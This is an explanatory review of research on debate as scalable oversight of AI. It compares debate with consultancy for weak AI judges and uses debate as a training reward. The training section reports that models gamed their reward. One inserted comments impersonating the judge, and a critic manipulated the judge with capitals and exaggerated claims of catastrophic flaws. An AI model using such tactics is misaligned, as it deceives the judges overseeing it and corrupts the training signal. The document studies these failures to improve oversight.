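| Qwen3.5-122B/35B, code | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro/3 Flash, puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | < 0.001 |
| Opus 4.6/4.5, puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 0.003 |
| gpt-oss-120B/20B, code | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 0.23 |
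| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B, code | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 0.93 |

The three gains contrast sharply with the mostly negative results that Elasky and Nakasako reported in February.

Macro-F1 is not an average of scores on individual questions, so McNemar's test doesn't apply to it. The researchers instead drew 10,000 new sets of problems from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference each time. The intervals contain the middle 95% of those results. They are much wider for the puzzles because there are only 120 puzzles, but the gains were large enough to be clear despite this.

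Elasky and colleagues conclude from the two null results only that debate brought no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points. The standard errors were about 1.2 points for gpt-oss and 1.7 for the weaker Qwen pairing, and multiplying the unrounded values by 2.8 gives minimum detectable effects of 3.3 and 4.6 points. For gpt-oss, a 10-point fall in the false positive rate would have raised macro-F1 by about 4.6 points. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of that size, but could easily have missed one half as large.

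Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the stronger Qwen pairing, wrongly accepted programs fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts. About 26% of the programs were wrong, so the false positive rate (the share of wrong programs that were accepted) fell from about 61% to 33%. This rate fell from about 70% to 47% for Opus and from about 49% to 22% for Gemini.

If the baseline is instead the answer alone, debate mainly helped Opus 4.5 recognise right answers. Without any speeches, the judge rejected right answers in 21% of all its verdicts and accepted wrong ones in 16.0%. The consultant's explanations cut wrong rejections to 2.5% of verdicts but raised wrong acceptances to 27.7%. Debate cut wrong rejections to 0.8% and raised wrong acceptances only to 18.5%.

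Debate also uses more computation than consultancy, since a second AI takes part. To test whether this explained the gain, the researchers ran two independent consultants on the code problems, both arguing for the proposers' answers. Adding a second consultant did not reproduce the gain from adding a critic. Macro-F1 rose by a non-significant 2.1 points in the stronger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points in the weaker one.

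The judge also did not need a long exchange. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict on 94–99% of questions whether they saw the full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. The researchers estimated that the shorter format cost $21 for the stronger Qwen pairing's 976 problems, compared with $58 for full debate. Later speeches may matter more in other settings. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that an additional round of debate during training could compensate for a weaker judge.

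### When a critic has something to add

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic offers a "usable advantage". This requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's claims.

The critic's decision to agree or disagree is a verdict, so the same measure applies to it. The table compares the critic's macro-F1, calculated from the paper's error counts, with that of a judge shown only the answer.

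| Pairing | Critic | Judge, answer alone | Critic's advantage | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 0.856 | 0.661 | +19.5 points | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro/3 Flash | 0.898 | 0.719 | +17.9 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6/4.5 | 0.741 | 0.621 | +12.0 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 0.735 | 0.729 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B/20B | 0.731 | 0.792 | −6.1 | +1.4 |

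The critic had a clear advantage in exactly the three pairings where debate helped. The judge's solve rate distinguishes those pairings from the other two less clearly, since it was 65% in the stronger Qwen pairing and 12.5% for Gemini. The researchers had also considered that a model is often better at checking an answer than at producing one, but this was true in all five pairings, so it can't explain why debate failed in two.

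Five pairings are too few to establish the rule. A quantity unrelated to debate would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and the researchers considered several quantities. Among those three, the pairing with the smallest critic advantage had the largest gain. The critic's advantage also varied along with the task and the models' general ability. Debate helped in both puzzle pairings, and ARC-AGI-2 is much harder than CodeContests+. The successful pairings were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate these explanations, and they call their condition a hypothesis.

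The evidence that judges must check claims comes from transcripts, which Claude Opus reviewed using a questionnaire. One question was whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so in 78–100% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. In the weaker Qwen pairing, the rate was 61–67% without a critic and 25–53% with one, and the drop was even larger for gpt-oss. No person checked Opus's labels, so these large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

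In one gpt-oss transcript, the critic raised a useful objection, but the judge still accepted a wrong program. In a problem called "Blocked Points", the right output for the input *n* = 0 is 1, but the proposed program prints 4. The critic named this input, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for *n* = 0. The program contained no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

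It is less clear how much the successful judges checked for themselves. Their scores under debate were within about 3 points of the critic's. In the stronger Qwen pairing, a judge that copied the critic's position would have scored 0.856, slightly more than the actual judge's 0.833. The June update of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that this judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics tend to fail on harder questions. Still, the researchers now think much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better verdicts, with the judge largely "rubber stamping" them.

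This weakens the second half of their condition. A judge can apparently gain from debate by following a good critic, even if it writes out steps that look like verification. The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, can't have followed the critic all the time, because it scored about 0.79 under debate and copying the critic would have lowered its score to 0.731.

### Replacing the judge

The pairings differ in their models, and sometimes in the task, as well as in the critic's advantage. In a more controlled test, Elasky and colleagues replaced only the judge in the stronger Qwen pairing and kept every program, speech and critic's position the same. The new judge was Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that had argued. They also tried a simpler judge prompt with both judges.

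| Judge and prompt | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

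With the original prompt, the stronger judge raised the consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score hardly changed. Debate's lead fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant (*p* = 0.12).

The comparison lost most of its ability to distinguish the protocols because the judge had become good enough to find most of the errors that the critic could show it. The benchmark had not become easier for the AI that wrote the programs. About 74% of the programs were right in every row, and no score came close to 1, so people could not have predicted this loss from the solve rate.

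In this experiment, the critic's own score of 0.856 acted much like a ceiling. Consultancy scored 16.4 points below it in the first row, then 8.2, 5.1 and 3.6 points below it in the others, and debate's lead shrank in the same order. This is partly arithmetic, because the debate score stayed almost constant, but it means the useful headroom was the distance to the critic's score rather than to a perfect score. A better critic might have restored debate's lead on the same problems.

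Debate's remaining 1.9-point lead may still be real, even though it is no longer statistically significant. The interval implies a standard error of about 1.25 points and a minimum detectable effect of 3.5 points. Reliably detecting a 1.9-point difference would take about (3.5 ÷ 1.9)² ≈ 3.4 times as many problems, or roughly 3,300. The new judge is also the same model as the AI it judges, so it no longer represents a weak supervisor. Replacing the judge therefore shows how debate's lead depends on the judge, but not how well debate works when the overseer is weaker.

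The effect of the prompt is harder to explain. The original prompt told the judge to work through an example, to distrust the proposer's defence, to reject a program only if it had found a failing input, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Removing these instructions raised the smaller judge's consultancy score by 8.2 points but its debate score by only 1.4. About half of debate's original lead therefore came from instructions that lowered the consultancy baseline. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate of debate's lead for this pairing.

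They suggest that the sceptical instructions had led the judge to reject correct programs. That can be only part of the reason, because such errors made up 3.5% of consultancy verdicts with the original prompt, and removing them all would have raised macro-F1 only to about 0.73, not 0.774. The judge must also have accepted fewer wrong programs with the simpler prompt. The original prompt's instructions to demand a failing input and to lean towards "correct" may have made the judge too lenient.

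A simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in every format, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in a readable form. Debate still made no significant difference in that pairing.

### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

In a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Julian Michael objected to its use of macro-F1. Judges tend to agree with a lone consultant, while debate leads to a more even mix of acceptances and rejections. Macro-F1 rewards an even mix, so debate might score higher without helping the judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

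Michael imagined two judges that guess at random, one accepting half of the answers and the other accepting 90%. If half of the answers are right, both judges are right half the time, but macro-F1 is 0.50 for the first and about 0.41 for the second. A protocol could therefore gain 9 points of macro-F1 just by changing how often the judge accepts answers.

A measure called Youden's J avoids this problem. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for comparing AI judges. With *s* and *f* again standing for the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers,

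*J* = *s* − *f*.

A random guesser accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its *J* is 0 however often it says yes. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1. Balanced accuracy, which is (*J* + 1) ÷ 2, is the accuracy the judge would have if half of the answers were right and *s* and *f* stayed the same. A 10-point gain in balanced accuracy is therefore a rise of 0.20 in *J*.

Collot and colleagues also show that *J* determines how much of the accuracy difference between two AIs appears in a judge's decisions. If one AI gives right answers 10 percentage points more often than another, the judge will accept its answers only 10 × *J* points more often. In the stronger Qwen pairing, *J* was about 0.34 under consultancy and 0.62 under debate, so the 10-point difference would shrink to about 3.4 points under consultancy and 6.2 under debate.

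Macro-F1 can rank two judges in the opposite order from *J*. In one example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 AI responses break a rule. One judge catches 76% of these responses and wrongly flags 15% of the others. A second judge catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The first judge has a higher *J* (0.61 against 0.49), but the second has a higher macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68) and higher accuracy, mostly because acceptable responses are much more common.

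Elasky and his co-authors acknowledged that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge accepts programs, and they checked how much this affected their results. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge accepted 86.4% of programs under consultancy and 79.0% under debate. Accepting programs at random at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.487 and 0.498, so the difference in acceptance rates accounts for only about 1 point of debate's 14-point lead over consultancy.

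The researchers also reported changes in accuracy and balanced accuracy, including results for three mathematics pairings that they had added in June.

| Task and pairing | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) | Gain in balanced accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro/3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6/4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) |
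| Code, Qwen3.5-122B/35B | +14.0 | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B/20B | +1.4 | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B/35B | +15.5 | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B/20B | +6.4 | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |

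Debate's lead over consultancy is significant in the same five pairings under macro-F1, accuracy and balanced accuracy, so the choice of macro-F1 didn't create it. Michael's concern does matter for the size of the gains. On mathematics, the stronger Qwen pairing gained 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in accuracy.

Such a discrepancy can arise when a judge initially accepts almost everything. Suppose 78% of answers are right, and the judge accepts all of them along with 88% of the wrong ones. If a critic lowers that 88% to 75%, accuracy rises by 2.9 points and balanced accuracy by 6.5. Macro-F1 rises by 10 points, because the F1 score for incorrect answers starts low and nearly doubles. All three gains come from the judge catching 13 more of every 100 wrong answers.

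### Mathematics results from June 2026

The June update tested three pairings on olympiad-style problems from three datasets, with 721 to 745 problems per pairing. The table gives macro-F1 for all four formats.

| Pairing | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B/20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
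| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Consultancy scored lowest in every row, 7 to 11 points below the answer alone. The researchers read transcripts and found that consultants often persuaded the judge to accept a wrong answer. Debate can beat consultancy just by lowering the score less. For gpt-oss, full debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but scored 0.4 points below the answer alone. In the weaker Qwen pairing, it scored 5 points below the answer alone. Only the stronger Qwen pairing scored higher with debate than with the answer alone.

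The number of successes therefore depends on the baseline. Debate helped in five of the eight combinations of task and pairing when compared with consultancy, but it gained more than about 1 point over the answer alone in only four, because gpt-oss on mathematics no longer counts. This fits the proposed condition fairly well, since the condition compares the critic with a judge who sees only the answer. But *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives no separate critic scores for mathematics, so it doesn't test the condition directly on that task.

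Mathematics has another problem, which the researchers originally gave as a reason to leave it out. The answer key covers only the final answer, and models often reached the right one through faulty reasoning. According to the original version of the post, this happened even on olympiad problems published too recently for the models to have memorised them. A critic that exposes a real gap in a proof could therefore lead the judge to reject an answer that matches the key. In one pilot debate, the critic instead accepted a wrong answer. The proposer answered 300 to a problem about sharing sweets among 25 students, and the critic checked the arithmetic but agreed without questioning how the proposer had interpreted the problem.

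In all of these pairings, the critic and judge came from the same company. A commenter on the post noted that such models may understand each other's arguments unusually well, but may also share blind spots. The researchers thought shared blind spots were the more likely problem and planned to test pairings of models from different families.

Michael also objected that a critic free to agree makes the protocol a "scaffolded grader" instead of an adversarial debate. In his view, scalable oversight needs tests in which the AIs have opposing goals. Elasky and his co-authors agreed that their debate was not adversarial. They had chosen open roles to give consultancy a fair chance, and they wanted to study both forms under training. Their experiment used models that nobody had trained to win debates, so it can't show whether a critic would remain useful once the proposer had learned to exploit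 the judge.

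## Debate as a training signal on questions chosen by solve rate

Irving and his co-authors proposed debate as a way to train AI models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Two studies from 2026 measured whether the proposer's own answers improve, which is what matters in training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many answers and selecting the best, while a team at Google DeepMind trained a model. In both studies, a critic led to more accurate answers than a judge alone, but their results differ on whether the critic has to improve along with the proposer.

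### Scoring answers instead of verdicts

The DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, was published in August 2026. In a post about it, Kenton and colleagues explain that they use the critic during training to make the reward more accurate, then discard it and keep only the proposer's first answer when the model is in use. They would accept a critic that lies, as long as the proposer's answers improve.

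Earlier training experiments couldn't measure improvement in a debater's own accuracy, because the experimenter assigns the answers in *QuALITY* debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* instead reports a gain of about 4 percentage points in the judge's accuracy.

A judge that gives poor verdicts can still provide a good training signal. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. It accepts every answer, so its verdicts don't distinguish right from wrong, but right answers still earn more reward. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) makes the similar point that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

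A judge may assess 95% of a model's usual answers correctly but give a high score to one unusual kind of wrong answer. Training then pushes the model towards that kind of answer, a problem called reward hacking.

Measuring the proposer's accuracy also changes the ceiling to the accuracy the proposer would reach with perfect feedback. A better protocol can add little if the proposer already gets nearly everything right or can't learn to do better, even when the judge misses many errors.

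### Imitating training on one question

Arcadia's method starts with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing 50 solutions to one question. The same model writes 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This takes about 52,500 calls to the model and costs about $500 per question.

The main judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, reads each exchange and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The proposer's score is the probability the judge gives to "yes". Judging adds only about $3 per question.

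The researchers then calculate what would happen if the proposer drew *n* of its solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the highest score. This is best-of-*n* selection, which the February experiment applied to speeches. If *k* is a solution's rank among the 50, with 50 for the highest score, then

probability of selection = (*k*/50)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/50)^*n*.

The top solution's chance of selection is 2% when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. The critic does the reverse, keeping whichever of *m* critiques lowers the proposer's score most. The researchers calculate each solution's expected score against that critic, then apply the proposer's selection to get the probability that the selected solution is right. They can strengthen the proposer or the critic separately without generating new samples, because all the samples already exist.

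The case for treating this as a stand-in for training comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the imitations using either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning. Under both methods, the imitation's score kept rising while the large model's score rose and then fell. The relationship between the two scores was similar for both methods, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

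Arcadia's selection is mild by comparison. Researchers often measure how far optimisation has moved a model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-*n* is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The KL divergence is about 1.4 for *n* = 10 and 2.0 for *n* = 20. Gao and colleagues went up to *n* = 60,000, where it is about 10. Returns diminish quickly as the number of samples grows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in quality can't exceed √(2 × KL) standard deviations, which is 1.7 for *n* = 10 and 2.0 for *n* = 20.

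Best-of-*n* also can't produce anything the original model wouldn't write or carry a trick over from one question to another, but training can do both. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model with a judge and no critic, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. Arcadia therefore regards success under best-of-*n* as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

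### Choosing questions with room to improve

Selection can help only if the 50 solutions include both right and wrong ones. If a share *r* of them is right, even a perfect judge can't raise the proposer's accuracy above

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*,

because there is always a chance that all *n* draws are wrong. The table shows this ceiling for *n* = 10.

| Solve rate | Highest accuracy with best-of-10 | Headroom |
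|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| 12.5% | 74% | 61 points |
| 30% | 97% | 67 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50 points |
| 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 98% | 100% | 2 points |

Arcadia Alignment selected 28 questions from three datasets. Ten were programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The rest came from ARC-AGI-1, the original set of coloured-grid puzzles, and miniF2F-Lean, which requires mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

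Sonnet 4.6 attempted each candidate question eight times, and the researchers kept those with a solve rate above 5% and no higher than 60%, meaning one to four right answers. This rule excludes questions with little room for improvement, but with only eight attempts per question, some of those selected will be easier than they seemed.

A solve rate also depends on how the model is used. The researchers switched off Sonnet's hidden reasoning to save money, which makes questions harder for it. This may be why they could still use ARC-AGI-1, although Elasky and colleagues had found the ARC-AGI puzzles too easy for recent models.

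The researchers repeated the analysis on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet solved at least once, but not every time, in 50 attempts. The general pattern was the same, so it doesn't depend on the 60% limit, though rebuttals helped more on ARC-AGI.

The second sample still doesn't represent the full datasets, since it leaves out every question that Sonnet always or never solved, and selection can't change the accuracy on those. In Al-Haque and Johnson's collection of programming tasks, only 17.7% had mixed results, so a 10-point gain on such tasks would raise accuracy over the whole collection by less than 2 points.

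### What critiques and rebuttals added

| | LiveCodeBench | ARC-AGI-1 | miniF2F-Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone | accuracy fell | accuracy rose by about 20 points | signs of reward hacking |
| Adding a critique | higher accuracy | higher accuracy | higher accuracy |
| Adding a rebuttal as well | higher still | higher still | lower accuracy |
| Debate compared with a longer solution | debate better | debate better | longer solution better |
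| Selecting the most damaging critiques | no detectable difference | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |

On LiveCodeBench, the solutions the judge rated highest were less accurate than Sonnet's average solution. Adding a critique lowered the proposer's scores but made the selected solutions more accurate, which is the benefit researchers hope to get from debate in training.

The comparison with longer solutions tests whether debate helps only because the models write more. The researchers let Sonnet think for as long as the longest debate before giving its solution. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

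Similar patterns appeared with other debaters, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and with two other judges. Letting the main judge reason before answering on LiveCodeBench changed little, except that the judge selected better solutions when there was no debate. But these checks reuse a small set of questions, so they don't show that the results apply to other problems.

### Why a stronger critic made no visible difference

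In Arcadia's experiment, choosing the most damaging of ten critiques was no better than using the critic's ordinary output, even though debate is supposed to work because each side tries to beat the other.

The researchers cite saturation as one reason. With a critique and a rebuttal, the selected solutions in two of the three domains were already close to the highest accuracy they could reach. Choosing questions by solve rate didn't prevent this, because best-of-10 can turn a 30% solve rate into 97% accuracy.

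The other reasons concern the strength of the selection. If the proposer chooses between only two solutions, both are often wrong, and then no critic can help. If the critic chooses among only a few critiques, the order of the solutions hardly changes. Stronger selection can have larger effects, but the estimates become noisier because they effectively depend on fewer samples. With best-of-10, the 50 solutions are only as informative as about ten equally weighted ones, and with best-of-20, about five.

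Ten questions are also too few to detect a small effect. If the effect of a stronger critic varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the minimum detectable effect on ten questions is 2.8 × 15 ÷ √10 ≈ 13 points. Detecting a 3-point effect would take about 196 questions and cost roughly $98,000. Without rebuttals, each question needs only about 2,550 calls, so the same test might cost about $5,000.

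The ordinary critic was also a stronger baseline than it sounds, because its score for each solution was an average over all 50 critiques. According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique had little effect except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A training run that used one critique per solution would get a much noisier reward, so "no optimisation" in this experiment doesn't correspond to a single untrained critic.

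The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, stronger critics helped because they were better at finding an input on which the program fails. In one of these problems, the program has to calculate the expected number of steps for a random walk to visit every node of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*, starting at the centre. Sonnet guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which gives the right answer of 20 for the sample input, *N* = 2 and *M* = 2.

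A weak critique tested the solution's formula with *N* = 2 and *M* = 1. The formula gives 6, and the critique miscalculated the correct answer as 6 too. The judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. A stronger critique used the same input, calculated the answer as 4 and identified the formula as wrong, and the score fell to 0.

The correct value is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and then four on average to reach the other. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails but wrong about the answer. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge favours persuasive ones, and this persuasive critique led to the right verdict despite its faulty arithmetic.

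On another problem, stronger selection made the result worse. Even the best critiques did not include an input that broke the program, so the judge had no sound evidence for rejecting it.

### Training a model with debate

Kenton and colleagues trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model learned to write solutions as the proposer and to argue against them as the critic, whose word limit ranged from 50 to 150 across runs. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

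The problems were suitably difficult for both models. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own, and the other model started slightly below that. The researchers contrast this with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, which the starting model had largely mastered. They think this is why that experiment had to restrict the model's reasoning.

The table gives the peak accuracy of three training methods on problems that weren't used in training: debate, training on the judge's verdict alone, and training on the true answers.

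| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of the proposer | Distance from training on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 4.7 points |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 77.3% | 0 |

Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. Training on the true answers reached only 77.3%, which left about 2.6 points of headroom for a better oversight protocol, as far as this experiment can measure it. Debate's accuracy of 74.7% was about 25 points short of perfect, but correct feedback didn't fix most of those errors either.

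Because the gap is so small, an error of 1 point in debate's peak would change the 45% figure by 21 percentage points. The upper limit comes from a single training run. If that run's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of the reported 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The limit may also be too low, since training on true answers led to more overfitting than training with a judge. A method that overfitted less might exceed 77.3%.

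Debate's 2.1-point lead over the judge alone is also less certain than it appears. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they note that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. They also located each run's peak using the same validation results they reported. This tends to favour debate, which stayed near its peak accuracy for longer and so had more chances of an unusually good result.

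Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important than the peaks themselves. Accuracy then fell with the judge alone, even as the reward kept rising, but stayed near its peak with debate. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so using the judge alone might leave them with a model well below the 72.6% in the table. Debate's practical advantage could then be much larger than 2.1 points.

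The critic also learned to manipulate the judge by using capital letters and claiming that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The word limit prevented this, but it may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

### Would harder questions settle it?

Arcadia suggests that a better critic might show a benefit on harder questions or with stronger optimisation of the proposer. Harder questions would reduce saturation, but at a 5% solve rate, a set of 50 solutions contains only two or three correct ones on average, so the result depends on how the judge happens to rank those few. The errors may also be too hard for any of the critiques to expose, as in the programming problem where stronger selection did harm.

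It would be more useful to choose questions on which an ordinary critic stops working, so that the proposer's score keeps rising while its accuracy falls, even with a critique. A stronger critic would then have errors to expose. Researchers would still need many more questions than Arcadia used, and new samples for the final comparison.

Training may produce such failures even when the questions aren't specially chosen, because the proposer can learn to exploit a critic that never changes. Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics in preliminary runs and found them no better than the judge alone. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. If they are right, a feature can matter in training even if a best-of-*n* experiment shows no effect.

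*RLAC* (2025) gives more detailed evidence. Its critic proposes a test that a program might fail, and an external checker runs the test. When the critic was kept fixed, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds of training. Some decline is expected as programs improve, but a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%, even though the model it faced ended up slightly better.

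This would be hard to see from the final scores alone. On HumanEval, the model started at 91.5% and reached 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the learning one, a difference between the critics of only two of the 164 problems. The test also differs from debate because the checker prevents a critic from winning by bluffing. The mathematics problems that Kenton and colleagues used would suit a full comparison of fixed and learning critics before a weak judge. But with only 4.7 points between the judge alone and the true answers, measuring the difference would take many problems and repeated training runs.

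## Experiments that vary the judge's ability or starting belief

A question can be hard for one judge and easy for another, so averaging over judges can hide differences, as averaging over questions can. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were 84% accurate overall, but two of them were right in all 36 debates they judged, and the rest were right about 79% of the time. Some of this difference may be luck, because with many judges, a few are likely to have perfect records by chance. Researchers get better evidence if they choose judges of different ability in advance, or ask judges what they believe before the debate starts, and then compare protocols within each group.

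### When a better judge stops helping

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a model of how a judge's general ability affects its success. They treat a debate as a game that the judge wins by finding the right answer. Each language model gets one rating as a judge and another as a debater, on the Elo scale used in chess:

probability that the judge wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((debater's rating − judge's rating)/400)).

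In the model, a judge's rating stays flat until its general ability reaches a certain minimum, because a judge below that level can't play the game at all. Above the minimum, the rating rises linearly with general ability until the judge plays as well as the game allows, and then it levels off.

As in item response theory, the same gain in ability raises accuracy less when accuracy is already high. A 100-point gain raises a judge's accuracy from 50% to 64% if the judge starts level with the debater, but only from 91% to 95% if it starts 400 points ahead.

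Engels and colleagues found both plateaus in a simple counting game, in which models stopped improving once they had discovered the winning strategy. Their debate results don't show the same pattern, so it is still a hypothesis that success in debate levels off at both ends. On TruthfulQA, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debater's stayed flat, and QuALITY and PrOntoQA gave similar results. On BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat. Accuracy near 100% would suggest that the BoolQ questions were too easy for every judge, and accuracy near 50% would suggest that they were too hard.

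Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, raise another problem. All the judges faced questions of the same difficulty, so the stronger ones may have scored higher because they knew more answers, not because they assessed debates better. Testing each judge on the same questions without a debate would help separate these explanations.

### A protocol whose advantage depends on the judge

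Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a protocol in which two AIs try to settle their disagreement before the judge decides. They asked two strong models the same questions and kept the questions that exactly one model answered correctly. In debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, each model read the other's reasoning, listed the points of conflict and could switch to the other's answer.

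The questions came from GPQA, from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing leading models. The table shows the judges' accuracy when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 argued.

| Dataset | Judge | Judge alone | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (126 questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 24.6% | 63.9% | 67.5% |
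| GPQA | Gemma 3 4B | 26.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SuperGPQA (153 questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 18.3% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| SuperGPQA | Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (88 questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 11.4% | 34.7% | 38.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemma 3 4B | 20.5% | 44.3% | 37.5% |

The two judges scored within 2 points of each other on every dataset under disagreement resolution, but differed by about 10 to 16 points under debate. Disagreement resolution left the judge little to decide, because the arguing models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions. Across both pairs of arguing models, GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The disagreement resolution score therefore mostly measures how often the arguing models settled on the right answer, and it depends on both models trying to find that answer.

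To compare judges by ability, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three on each dataset by their accuracy when working alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. These differences average almost zero, so the choice of protocol would have appeared not to matter if the results had been averaged over the judges.

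The evidence for this pattern is weak. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the three differences, each based on at most 367 questions. Even if the two protocols gave different outcomes on only 20% of those questions, the minimum detectable effect would be about 6.5 points, which is larger than any of the three differences. If the pattern is real, it could be explained by better judges getting more out of a debate while the score for disagreement resolution stays the same.

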